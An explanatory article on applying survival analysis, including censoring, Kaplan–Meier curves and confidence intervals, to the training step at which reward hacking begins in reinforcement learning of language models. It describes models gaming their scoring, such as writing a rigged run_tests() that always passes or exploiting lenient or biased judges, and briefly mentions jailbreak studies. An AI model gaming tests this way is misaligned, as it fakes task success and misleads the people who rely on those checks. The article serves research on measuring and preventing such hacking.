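# Survival analysis of the training step at which reward hacking begins

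## Reward hacking, training runs and time-to-event data

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. It often begins partway through training. When researchers run the same training recipe several times, hacking may begin at step 80 in one run, at step 250 in another, and not at all before training stops in a third. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, including cases where the event has not happened when observation ends. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients survive, and engineers how long machine parts last. Here the unit is a training run, time is measured in training steps, and the event is the onset of hacking.

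### What happens in a training step

For example, in *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two small language models on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. The prompt describes a problem and tells the model that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its solution, but does not show the function.

A reinforcement learning run repeats a cycle called a training step. In each step, the model writes several responses to each of a few problems, a program scores every response, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. By default, a step in SimHack covers 16 problems with 16 responses each, for a total of 256 responses, and a run lasts a few hundred steps.

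A response scores half a point if its code compiles, plus three points if the code passes either a proper hidden test suite or a weaker check. The researchers deliberately included the weaker check as a flaw. It runs whatever `run_tests()` function the model has written, so a response with a wrong solution and a test function that always passes can score the full 3.5 points.

Rigging the test function is one of many exploits, or particular ways of reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general problem as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and the proxy reward that training maximises. Hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that raise the proxy and degrade the objective. Their examples include padding an answer with words, manipulating a judge and rewriting tests.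 When no program can check an answer, a second language model often scores it, and these judges make odd mistakes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that some of the judges in their experiments frequently accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

### Why an exploit needs unequal rewards

Both of these studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath work. Algorithms of this family need a baseline, because a reward of 3.5 means little unless we know the model's usual reward on that problem. The older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate this baseline. GRPO instead compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is why GRPO often draws far more responses per prompt than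 its predecessors.

The formula, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it, is short. If the responses to one prompt earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, then response i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, a negative one less likely.

Suppose all 16 responses to a hard coding problem compile, none solves it, and one contains a rigged `run_tests()`. That response earns 3.5 and the other 15 earn 0.5. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73, so the exploit's advantage (its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation) is about +3.9. On an easier problem, where 12 responses solve the task honestly and the exploit is the thirteenth success, its advantage drops to about +0.5. If all 16 responses earn 3.5, whether honestly or by exploit, every advantage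 is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that, in general, advantages within a group always sum to zero and a group with identical rewards contributes no gradient. Training therefore reinforces an exploit only when rewards within the group differ, and most strongly when the exploit is the only rewarded response. For groups of eight, Lyu and colleagues write the advantage of a rewarded response as √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. Early in their runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard prompts and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones, which gives advantages of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones.

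The derivation also implies that every token in a response receives the same advantage. If a response contains both a correct solution and a rigged test function, the update reinforces both, although the solution alone would have earned the points. An exploit can therefore become more common even when it adds nothing to the reward.

### What a seed changes

A model's responses are sampled at random, and the seed is the number that fixes the random draws. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the seed determined the order of the fine-tuning data, the sampling of responses during training, and the evaluation. With a different seed, the model writes different responses at step 1. These earn different rewards and produce slightly different weights, which the model then uses to generate its responses at step 2.

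Such differences tend to average out for common behaviour, but much less so for a rare exploit. If a model produces a rewarded exploit once in 10,000 responses, a step with 256 responses has about a 2.5% chance of containing at least one. About one run in ten would produce the exploit within the first four steps, and another one in ten would still not have produced it after ninety. This spread comes only from chance in when the exploit is first sampled, before reinforcement has made it more common.

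The step at which reward hacking begins varies even between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues trained ten runs with different seeds under each of eight recipes, then repeatedly split each group of ten in half. The median onsets of the two halves differed by 23.5% on average. They concluded that it makes more sense to predict a distribution of onset steps than a single number. Changing the recipe or the flaw also shifts the distribution. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when known biases were planted in judges that score by a rubric, onset times differed substantially between types of bias.

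### Two summaries that lose information

Reporting that "five of ten runs hacked" leaves out when those five began and how long the other five ran. The fraction is the same whether five runs hacked by step 40 while the rest stayed clean to step 1,000, or five hacked around step 290 while the rest stopped, still clean, at step 300. Something seems to protect half the runs in the first case, whereas the clean runs in the second may have been a few steps from hacking. The fraction also depends on the training budget, since longer training can raise it but not lower it.

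The average onset among runs that hacked is arguably a worse summary, although it looks more informative. Suppose a run that has not yet hacked has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of starting at each step, and training stops at step 300. About 26% of runs will hack, with an average onset near step 143. If the chance is instead 1 in 10,000 per step, only 3% of runs will hack, with an average onset near step 150. The true average wait is ten times longer, 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, but the average onset is only about seven steps later because it mostly reflects the length of training.

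Researchers often enter the last training step as the onset of every run that never hacked, as Deng and colleagues do for runs that stay below their threshold. This doesn't change the median as long as more than half the runs hacked before the end, but it makes the mean too low. In the example with a 1-in-1,000 chance, the mean comes out at 259 steps, about a quarter of the true value. According to *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021), researchers who compare search algorithms commonly make a cruder substitution, replacing an unfinished run time with the cutoff or with ten times the cutoff.

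In survival analysis, a run that had shown no reward hacking when training stopped at step 300 enters the data as "onset later than step 300", rather than being assigned an exact onset step. Statisticians call such a record right-censored.

### Survival function, hazard and cumulative hazard

Let T be the step at which a run begins to hack. The survival function is the probability that the run has not begun by step t:

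S(t) = P(T > t).

It starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level. The hazard is the chance of onset at step t for a run that has not hacked before it:

h(t) = P(T = t, given T ≥ t).

Unlike a plain count of onsets, the hazard is conditional on a run still being clean. If few runs begin to hack after step 200, hacking may be unlikely at that stage, or few clean runs may be left. The hazard distinguishes these cases because it divides the number of onsets by the number of runs still clean.

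Each function determines the other. To be clean after step 3, a run has to get through step 1, then step 2, then step 3, and its chance of getting through any one of them is one minus the hazard there. Hence

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and in the other direction h(t) = (S(t − 1) − S(t)) / S(t − 1).

The cumulative hazard adds up the risk that a run has passed through so far:

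H(t) = h(1) + h(2) + … + h(t).

The cumulative hazard H(t) can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. When the hazard at each step is small, the survival probability S(t) is close to e^(−H(t)). For example, a constant hazard of 0.025 per step gives H(100) = 2.5, and survival after 100 steps is about 8% whether calculated exactly or with this approximation.

Suppose a recipe has a hazard of zero for 50 steps, 0.02 per step for the next 50, and 0.002 from then on. Survival is 100% at step 50, 36% at step 100 and 24% at step 300. A second recipe with a constant hazard of 0.0047 also ends at 24%, so counting hacked runs at the end would not distinguish the two. In the first recipe, the risk is highest between steps 50 and 100, and something about training in that stretch needs explaining. In the second, a clean run faces the same risk at step 10 as at step 290.

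None of these functions can be estimated beyond the last observed step. Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, give the example of a sample in which half die in one day and the other half are still alive after 1,000 days. They write that one should report a survival of 0.50 at 1,000 days, not at infinity. Likewise, S(300) = 0.5 describes only the first 300 steps and is not evidence that half of all runs are immune to reward hacking.

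### Where the method comes from

Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, traces survival analysis to John Graunt's 1662 life table for London and to Edmond Halley, who three decades later worked out the probability of dying within the next year in order to price annuities. Chen also stresses that the "time" in such data need not be literal time. It can be any count that runs up to an event, so training steps can be used.

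The modern treatment of unfinished observations goes back to Kaplan and Meier. They wanted to account for what they called losses, such as patients who drop out of contact after an operation, or vacuum tubes whose test is cut short because somebody breaks them or needs the bench. In their worked example, 100 items go on test in one year and 1,000 more in the next, and the test ends after the second year. Of all 1,100 items, 280 survive their first year, or 25.5%. Only the first batch gets a second year, and 15 of its 30 remaining items survive it. Multiplying 0.255 by 0.50 gives a two-year survival of 12.7%. Leaving out the 250 items from the second batch that were still working when the test ended would give 15 out of 850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd. Böhmer had proposed the same product in 1912, but later writers had overlooked it. The method is now routine in medicine,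 and *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* reports that more than 70% of clinical oncology papers use it.

Computer scientists have also applied survival analysis to the run times of search algorithms. An algorithm that makes random choices may solve a puzzle in a second with one seed and run for hours with another, so experimenters set a cutoff and treat unfinished runs as censored. *Bayes DistNet* (2020) credits Gagliolo and Schmidhuber with bringing censored samples into run-time prediction in 2006. Gagliolo and Legrand's chapter "Algorithm Survival Analysis" (2010) reviews the statistics of using survival models to choose between algorithms while they run. Stopping the slower algorithms early saved computation, and the stopped runs still counted as data.

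A training run that finds an exploit by chance resembles a randomised search that finds a solution, and both produce records of the same form. But many random searches follow the same rule on every try, whereas a model in training changes with every step, so its hazard can drift for reasons other than chance.

A more recent use concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it should refuse. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent each of 60 harmful prompts to three small models up to ten times, word for word, and treated a prompt that failed ten times as censored. After ten attempts, the estimated survival was 48% for Phi-3 Mini, 90% for Llama 3.2 and 93% for Qwen 3. Time here is measured in attempts on a finished model, so only the method carries over to training. The paper also shows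 how easy it is to make the mistake of averaging over events alone. It lists a median time to jailbreak of two attempts for Llama 3.2, but 90% of that model's prompts survived all ten, so the median can only describe the six prompts that worked.

Survival analysis of reward hacking is only weeks old. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues studied the distribution of onset steps in a data set of 325 runs, but without censoring. The first survival model of hacking onset appears to be a Cox regression for several exploits competing within a run, which Lyu and colleagues published in November 2026 and reported in one sentence of their results.

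## Turning training logs into survival records

A training log usually holds a reward, a batch of responses and perhaps a hacking rate for every step. Survival analysis needs only three entries per run: the step at which the clock starts, the last step observed, and whether observation ended because the run began to hack. Defining these entries is most of the work, and different definitions can produce different data from the same log. Cancer researchers have the same problem when they reconstruct patients' histories from hospital files. In *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies*, Zabor, Pennell and Patil (2026) advise them to settle every definition before extracting any data, because case-by-case judgements can bias the result.

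### One record per run

Suppose researchers run one training recipe with ten seeds. They plan 400 steps for each run and check each model for hacking every 10 steps from step 0. Five runs begin to hack, a hardware crash ends one at step 150, and four reach step 400 without hacking. The runs give the following records.

| Run | Last clean evaluation | First hacking evaluation | Recorded step | Status |
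|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 60 | onset |
| B | 80 | 90 | 90 | onset |
| C | 80 | 90 | 90 | onset |
| D | 120 | 130 | 130 | onset |
| E | 150 | none | 150 | censored: hardware crash |
| F | 200 | 210 | 210 | onset |
| G, H, I, J | 400 | none | 400 | censored: planned end |

Run E stays in the data as clean up to step 150. Dropping it would discard 150 steps of evidence, and recording it as clean to step 400 would add 250 steps for which there is no evidence.

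The last step observed is the last step at which the run was known to be clean, which can be earlier than the last step trained. If a run trains to step 400 but the hacking detector last worked at step 350, its record should end at 350. Ending it at 400 would be equivalent to a mistake Zabor and colleagues describe in medicine, where researchers use the date a patient was last known to be alive as the date the patient was last known to be free of cancer.

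The status column matters as much as the step. In the split-half comparison by Deng and colleagues, the median onsets differed by between 9% and 45% for seven recipes but were identical for the eighth, which had a lower learning rate. Most of that recipe's runs probably never reached the threshold and were recorded at the final training step, which would make both medians equal to the length of training. Without a status column, the identical medians look like perfect agreement about when hacking begins.

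The clock should start at the same point in every run, before any hacking has begun. The natural choice is step 0 of reinforcement learning, even if other training came before it. If a model is already hacking at step 0, it learned the exploit earlier and the onset can't be observed, so the run should be counted separately. Lyu and colleagues handle a milder version of this problem by defining the event as a clear rise in hacking since step 0, so that errors the judge was already making don't count as an onset.

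If the first evaluation is at step 50 and finds hacking, the onset is left-censored, meaning we know only that it came before that evaluation. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a cancer that has already returned when doctors first examine the patient three months after surgery. Evaluating the model at step 0 is an easy way to avoid this.

A subtler error, called immortal time bias, arises when researchers group runs by something measured after the clock starts. Suppose they count from step 0 and compare runs that were solving half their problems honestly at step 100 with all the others. A run that hacked at step 60 and gave up honest solutions can't enter the first group, so the way that group is defined guarantees it 100 hack-free steps. One remedy is to restart the clock at step 100 and compare only the runs that have not yet hacked.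 Seven of the ten invented runs would remain.

### Deciding when hacking has begun

Hacking often spreads gradually, so the onset depends on the rule used to detect it. Deng and colleagues take the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. Lyu and colleagues use a much lower threshold. Every 10 steps, their model answers 100 evaluation problems twice, and they count the wrong responses that use a given exploit and that the judge still accepts. Onset is the first of two consecutive evaluations at which the share of such responses is at least five percentage points above its level at step 0. A run can meet this rule long before half its responses hack, or without ever reaching half.

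The two teams also classify individual responses differently. Deng and colleagues count a rigged test function as a hack even if the response fails to earn the points or the solution next to it is correct. Lyu and colleagues count only wrong answers that the judge accepts. A failed attempt therefore raises the hacking rate in the first study but not in the second.

Requiring a second consecutive evaluation above the threshold protects against noise. Suppose an exploit appears in 2% of responses throughout training, including 4 of the 200 sampled at step 0. If the threshold is a rise of 2.5 points, nine or more exploits in a later sample of 200 would count as an onset. Chance alone produces that many in about 2% of samples, so over 30 independent evaluations nearly half of such runs would show at least one false onset. Requiring two in a row cuts that share to about 1%.

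The choice of onset rule made a modest difference in 24 of Lyu and colleagues' runs, where their rule found nine onsets, counted separately for each exploit. Halving the threshold or accepting a single evaluation gave ten, and doing both gave twelve. Doubling the threshold still gave nine. Requiring confirmation has a small drawback at the end of training, because a rise that first appears at the last evaluation can't be confirmed. The safest record for such a run is censored at the evaluation before.

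Instead of defending one threshold, researchers can try several and report the spread. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this in a test environment called CHERRL. There, one judge scores each response for quality and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response shows a planted bias, such as a liking for self-praise. Because the log keeps the two scores apart, two signals are available at each step:

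- the average gap between the reward with the bonus and the reward without it;
- the percentage of top-scoring responses that show the bias.

The researchers smooth each signal over a five-step window centered on the current step. They then pair each gap threshold (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) with each percentage threshold (15, 20, 25 or 30). For each of the twelve pairs, the candidate onset is the first step at which the gap and the percentage both reach their thresholds. The most frequent candidate becomes the reference onset, with ties going to the earlier step, and the earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it. Because the smoothing uses two later steps, the procedure suits finished logs better than live alarms.

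One run with a self-praise bias has an onset of 478 [478, 492], so the choice of thresholds hardly matters there. In a run that rewarded a three-part format, the onset is 301 [301, 443]. The model adopted the format gradually, and the most lenient and strictest threshold pairs give onsets 142 steps apart. If training had stopped at step 400, the run would have had an onset at 301 under some thresholds and been censored under others.

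Little of this uncertainty about when hacking began comes from difficulty in recognising a hack. Five of the paper's authors graded the shortcut in 120 responses as absent, weak or dominant, without knowing which training step each response came from. They agreed unanimously on 85 responses, and on 34 of the other 35 their grades differed by only one level. A sensible precaution is to repeat the survival analysis with the earliest and then the latest candidate step and see whether the conclusion changes.

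The rule also has to cover runs that stop hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on programming problems with three planted exploits, and one of their runs learned to hack and then stopped. If the event is the first onset, that run still counts as having had the event, and it does not return to the set of runs at risk. Studying relapse would require a second clock that starts at the recovery.

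### Onsets between two evaluations

The interval [478, 492] comes from applying different thresholds to the same detailed log. Run A's rule is fixed, but its onset is uncertain because nobody checked the run between step 50, when it was clean, and step 60, when it was hacking. The onset is therefore interval-censored, and no choice of threshold can recover the missing steps. A run can have both kinds of uncertainty at once.

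Many analyses ignore this and use the step of detection, as the table does. *Parametric frailty models for clustered data with arbitrary censoring* warns that using the end of the interval biases hazard estimates, and that using the midpoint reduces the bias. The midpoints for the five invented onsets are 55, 85, 85, 125 and 205. A shift of five steps is minor over a 400-step run, but it matters more when onsets come early. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the first onsets fell at steps 40, 50 and 60, two runs at each, so a 10-step gap is up to a quarter of the recorded time. These ties may also come from the evaluation schedule, like the tie between runs B and C.

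Sparse evaluation can create a false pattern in the onset times. If the researchers had checked the ten invented runs only every 100 steps, the five onsets would appear at 100, 100, 100, 200 and 300, and the crashed run would be known to be clean only up to step 100. The first 99 steps would look safe, followed by three onsets at once. A reader might attribute this cluster to a change in the models at step 100, when it came from the evaluation schedule. For this reason, Zabor and colleagues suggest checking survival curves for large drops that occur at regular intervals.

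They also recommend recording both ends of the interval, so that methods for interval-censored data can still be used. Another option is to save checkpoints often, evaluate only a few of them, and then go back and evaluate those saved between the last clean evaluation and the first hacking one. When comparing two recipes, both need the same evaluation schedule, because otherwise the one with fewer evaluations will seem to hack later.

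### Steps, responses or rewarded exploits

Training steps are a convenient time scale because every log records the step number, but steps can contain very different amounts of experience. In their main comparison, Deng and colleagues varied the number of responses per problem from 16 to 64, so each step contained from 256 to 1,024 responses.

Suppose one recipe samples 256 responses per step, with hacking beginning at step 100, while another samples 512, with hacking beginning at step 60. Hacking begins 40 steps sooner under the second recipe, but after more responses (30,720 instead of 25,600). Both measures are valid. Engineers can use the step count to schedule checks, while the response count is closer to the number of chances the model had to find the exploit.

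The hazard per step also depends on the batch size. If each response has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being a rewarded exploit, the average wait for the first one is 10,000 responses, which is about 40 steps with 256 responses per step and about 20 steps with 512. Measured in steps, the larger batch doubles the hazard even though the model and the flaw are the same. Deng and colleagues found that more responses per problem can bring the onset forward in steps, and part of that effect may come simply from sampling more responses at each step.

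Changing the clock does not remove every effect of a larger batch, however. Researchers can double the batch by using twice as many problems or by sampling twice as many responses to each one. Sampling more responses per problem also doubles the size of the groups within which GRPO compares rewards. If rewards take only two values, a lone rewarded response in a group of n has an advantage of √(n − 1), which rises from 3.9 to 5.6 as the group grows from 16 to 32. But the update averages over twice as many responses, so that single exploit contributes roughly a quarter less to the update.

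Golechha and colleagues skip updates for groups in which every response earns the same reward. The model can then learn from fewer responses than it samples, so a log should record both numbers.

A third possible clock counts only rewarded exploit responses. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiment, exploits had accumulated between 234 and 804 rewarded responses by their onset. This clock suits the question of how many rewards it takes before an exploit spreads. It cannot measure the wait before the first rewarded exploit, because it stays at zero until then. It also partly measures the outcome, since a run with hundreds of rewarded exploits is by most definitions already on its way to hacking.

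Within a single recipe with a fixed batch size, time can be measured in either steps or responses. At 256 responses per step, run A's onset at step 60 becomes response 15,360 and the planned end at step 400 becomes response 102,400, but the order and relative spacing of the runs stay the same. The choice matters when recipes with different batch sizes are plotted on the same graph.

### Why observation ended

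Right-censored records are useful only if the runs that leave observation are similar to the runs that stay. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* gives the formal condition, known as independent censoring. If C is the step at which observation would end, then at every step t

P(T = t, given T ≥ t) = P(T = t, given T ≥ t and C ≥ t).

In words, the hazard among clean runs still under observation equals the hazard among all runs that are still clean. Statistical independence of T and C guarantees this, but is a slightly stronger condition. In practice, according to Clark and colleagues, a patient who drops out at a given time should be as likely to have the event later as one who stays.

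A fixed horizon meets the condition. Runs G to J stopped at step 400 because that was the planned length for every seed. Run E's crash also meets it, provided that the fault had nothing to do with the model's behaviour. The cause of the crash is worth checking. A broken power supply is unrelated to reward hacking, but a memory failure caused by very long responses may not be.

A time limit in hours can bias the estimated hazard. Lyu and colleagues' main runs took 2.7 hours when an exploit took over, because the exploit responses were short, and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise. Suppose the cluster stops every job after five hours. Among runs still below the onset threshold, those already producing many short exploits would reach later steps than those producing none. The runs remaining at late steps would therefore be closer to onset than those cut off earlier, and the estimated hazard at those steps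 would be too high.

The opposite bias arises when someone stops a run because its reward looks suspicious. A sudden jump in reward is often an early sign of hacking, so the stopped runs are the ones most likely to hack soon. Suppose an engineer had stopped runs B and C at step 80 and run D at step 120, in each case one evaluation before the run's onset. The data would show two onsets instead of five. The standard calculation would treat the three stopped runs as no more likely to hack than the runs that stayed clean to step 400, and the recipe would look much safer than it is. The same problem occurs in clinical trials when patients withdraw because their condition is getting worse.

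Stopping a run after its recorded onset does not affect this analysis, since the event is already in the data. If the rule requires a second evaluation to confirm onset, the run has to continue until then. When a run must be stopped before a recorded onset, for cost or safety, the record should at least include the reason and the reward history. Researchers can then calculate the range of possible onsets, from two if none of the three stopped runs would have hacked to five if all of them would have. Early stopping does not undermine a conclusion that holds in both cases.

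*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a more refined correction, inverse probability of censoring weighting. This method estimates each subject's chance of remaining under observation and gives more weight to those who stayed when similar subjects left. If engineers stop half of all suspicious runs at random, each suspicious run they let continue counts twice. If they stop all of them, the method fails because there is no comparable run to weight. With only ten runs, the correction would depend on one or two of them even if engineers stopped only half of the suspicious ones.

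### Runs that collapse and runs that barely learn

Some runs end with a training breakdown, in which the model produces almost nothing that earns reward. If this happens before hacking begins, the model can't hack while the breakdown lasts. Survival analysts call an event that prevents the one under study a competing event. It needs its own status in the data, separate from hacking and ordinary censoring.

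How to record a collapse depends on the question. Suppose run E had collapsed at step 150 instead of crashing. An analyst estimating when runs would start hacking if none collapsed could record it as censored, but this assumes that collapsed runs would otherwise have behaved like the rest. An analyst estimating what share of runs will hack by step 400 should treat the collapse as a separate outcome, because that share depends on how often training collapses.

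A collapse also isn't always permanent. Golechha and colleagues found that in several long runs the reward fell to near zero and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. They don't know why. In the example they describe in detail, the model had already hacked before the collapse, so the first onset was on record. But their finding is a good reason to keep training and monitoring a run that collapses before any hacking has occurred.

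Another difficulty is that some runs never hack because they have learned very little. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. MONA is a training method meant to prevent such multi-step hacks by limiting how far ahead the agent plans and rewarding it with the approval of a more far-sighted overseer. In the original experiment's data, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% hacking, while MONA with a perfect overseer ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour.

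Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best run again showed no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that most of the new results come from a single seed.

This run is easy to enter as a survival record because it was clean at step 1,536 and then censored. The fair comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning over the same 1,536 steps, which may not have led to hacking either. It would therefore be a mistake to compare this run's zero with the 91.5% and credit the learned overseer with the difference.

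Training longer doesn't show whether a model would learn an exploit if the model hardly ever tries it. In one of Lyu and colleagues' control runs, the model had no prior training on exploits, and only five of its 76,800 sampled responses used any of the 14 exploits under study. The run had no onset, but it barely tested the flaws in the judge. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, two models failed to learn hacking in either of two seeds when they knew of the exploits only from synthetic documents. Both learned it when the prompt also described the exploits. How well the model did the intended task and how many exploit responses it sampled are therefore worth recording for every censored run. The exploit counts would distinguish a run that sampled the exploit hundreds of times but was still clean at step 400 from one that was clean because it never sampled the exploit.

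## The Kaplan–Meier curve for a handful of runs

Of the ten invented runs, five began to hack, run E crashed at step 150, and four were still clean at step 400. Without the crash, we could estimate the survival function S(t) as the fraction of the ten runs that had not begun to hack by step t. But we don't know whether run E would still have been clean at step 200. The Kaplan–Meier estimator counts run E for the steps it completed and leaves it out afterwards.

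### From hazards to a product

S(t) is the product of one minus the hazard at each step up to t, so we can estimate the whole curve by estimating the hazards.

Suppose r runs are at risk at some step and d of them begin to hack there. If each has the same chance h of onset, the probability of this outcome is proportional to

h^d × (1 − h)^(r − d).

Chen shows that the value of h that makes the observed outcome most probable is d/r, the share of at-risk runs that began to hack. Putting d/r in place of the hazard gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

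Ŝ(t) = the product of (1 − d/r) over all onset steps up to t.

Steps without an onset contribute a factor of 1, so they don't change the product. The formula requires no assumption about whether the hazard rises, falls or stays level. For the ten runs, four factors are below 1.

| Step | At risk | Onsets | Factor | Ŝ after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
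| 130 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 6 | 0 (run E crashes) | 1 | 0.60 |
| 210 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 4 | 0 (training ends) | 1 | 0.48 |

The median onset is the first step at which the curve reaches 0.5 or less, which is step 210 for these ten runs. Similarly, the 20th percentile is the first step at which the curve reaches 0.8 or less, which is step 90, where it drops from 0.90 to 0.70. Deng and colleagues also score their predictions at the 20th percentile, which they use as a conservative estimate of how long a recipe can train before hacking becomes dominant.

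### What the crashed run contributes

Run E is at risk at steps 60, 90 and 130, so it makes the curve's drop at each of those steps smaller. Deleting it would lower the estimate after step 130 from 0.60 to 5/9, or 0.56, and the estimate at step 400 from 0.48 to 0.44.

Run E's departure also makes each later drop in the curve larger. Each run starts with a weight of 0.10. When run E leaves, the estimator in effect divides its weight equally among the five runs that are still clean, which raises each of their weights to 0.12. Run F's onset at step 210 therefore lowers the curve by 0.12, while run A's onset at step 60 lowered it by 0.10.

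This division is fair only if run E would have had the same prospects as those five runs, which is the independent censoring condition. Kaplan and Meier make a similar assumption and warn that in practice it "deserves careful scrutiny". With a single crash, two extra calculations show how much depends on it:

- If run E would have begun to hack at the next evaluation, step 160, then four of ten runs would be clean at step 400 and S(400) would be 0.40.
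- If run E would have stayed clean to the end, five of ten would be clean and S(400) would be 0.50.

These worst-case bounds hold whatever caused the crash, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 0.48 must lie between them. The estimate is close to the upper bound because four of the five runs that remained after the crash stayed clean.

The bounds widen quickly as more runs are lost. If runs G and H had also crashed at step 250, the Kaplan–Meier estimate would still be 0.48, but the lower bound would drop to 0.20.

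### Greenwood's formula and the log-log interval

Even without a crash, another ten seeds would give a different curve. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a variance formula that Major Greenwood published in 1926. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives it by treating the onsets at each step as outcomes of r independent trials with the same chance of an onset.

The estimated hazard d/r then has a variance of about h(1 − h)/r. Taking logarithms turns the product for Ŝ into a sum, and each onset step adds d/(r(r − d)) to the variance of that sum. Converting back from logarithms gives

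variance of Ŝ(t) ≈ Ŝ(t)² × the sum of d/(r(r − d)) over onset steps up to t.

For the ten runs at step 400, the sum is

1/(10 × 9) + 2/(9 × 7) + 1/(7 × 6) + 1/(5 × 4) = 0.117.

The square root of the sum in Greenwood's formula is 0.342, and multiplying it by the survival estimate of 0.48 gives a standard error of 0.16. The single onset at step 210 accounts for 43% of the sum because only five runs were still at risk.

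The plain 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.16 to 0.80. Statisticians usually prefer to calculate the interval on another scale, log(−log S), and then convert its ends back to probabilities. With the formula that Roskes (2025), in *KoMbine*, gives for this version, the ends are

Ŝ^exp(±1.96 × 0.342 / |log Ŝ|),

which works out at 0.16 to 0.74. Probabilities converted back from this scale can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. According to *Sample size calculations for single-arm survival studies* (2020), several studies recommend the log-log interval because it performs better in small samples, where the estimate itself is far from normally distributed when survival is close to 0 or 1.

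### Why the plain interval fails with few runs

The plain interval can include survival probabilities above 1, which are impossible. This is easiest to see early in the curve. After step 60, the estimate is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.095, so the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.09.

Before step 60, no run has begun to hack, so the survival estimate is 1, Greenwood's variance is zero, and the confidence interval has no width. Yet if the true probability of surviving to that step were 0.70, all ten runs would reach it without hacking about 3% of the time. The log-log interval doesn't fix this, because it is undefined when the estimate is 1.

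Fay, Mateja and Grieco (2026), in *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint*, describe a vaccine trial in catfish. All 20 fish in one vaccinated group survived to day 26, and all 20 in its control group died. The standard method estimates the difference in survival as exactly 1, with a confidence interval from 1 to 1, even though groups of 20 fish leave some uncertainty about the true difference.

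Another weakness is that Greenwood's variance changes only when there is an onset. Suppose three of the four clean runs had crashed at step 250. Only one run would then still be at risk at step 399, but the standard error of the estimate there would still be 0.16. The log-log interval uses the same variance and has the same flaw.

Fay and colleagues recommend the beta product confidence procedure, which was designed for small samples and heavy censoring. It replaces each factor (1 − d/r) with a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters r − d + 1 and d, which represents the factor's plausible values. Repeatedly drawing a new set of factors and multiplying them together gives a distribution for S(t), and its 97.5th percentile is the upper limit. For the lower limit, the procedure multiplies by one more random factor to allow for the possibility that one of the remaining runs was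 about to hack.

The table compares the 95% intervals for the ten runs. The log interval is similar to the log-log interval but uses the log S scale.

| Method | Just after step 60 (Ŝ = 0.90) | Just before step 400 (Ŝ = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.71 to 1.09 | 0.16 to 0.80 |
| Log | 0.73 to 1.11 | 0.25 to 0.94 |
| Log-log | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.16 to 0.74 |
| Beta product | 0.55 to 1.00 | 0.15 to 0.81 |

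The confidence interval can therefore depend on the software. R's survival package uses the log interval by default, and the Python package lifelines uses the log-log interval. For the same ten runs, an R user would report 0.25 to 0.94 and a Python user 0.16 to 0.74. *Simple imputation method for meta-analysis of survival rates* also notes that defaults differ between packages, so a report should name the method.

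When no run is lost before the step in question, the beta product interval is the same as the exact interval for a simple proportion, so it is easy to add sampling error to the worst-case bounds. Four clean runs out of ten give an interval of 0.12 to 0.74, and five out of ten give 0.19 to 0.81. The range from 0.12 to 0.81 includes both intervals, whatever would have happened to run E, and its width comes far more from having only ten runs than from the crash.

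The median is just as uncertain. The log-log interval for S(t) contains 0.5 at every step from 60 to 400, so the 95% interval for the median onset, estimated at step 210, starts at step 60 and has no upper limit within the data.

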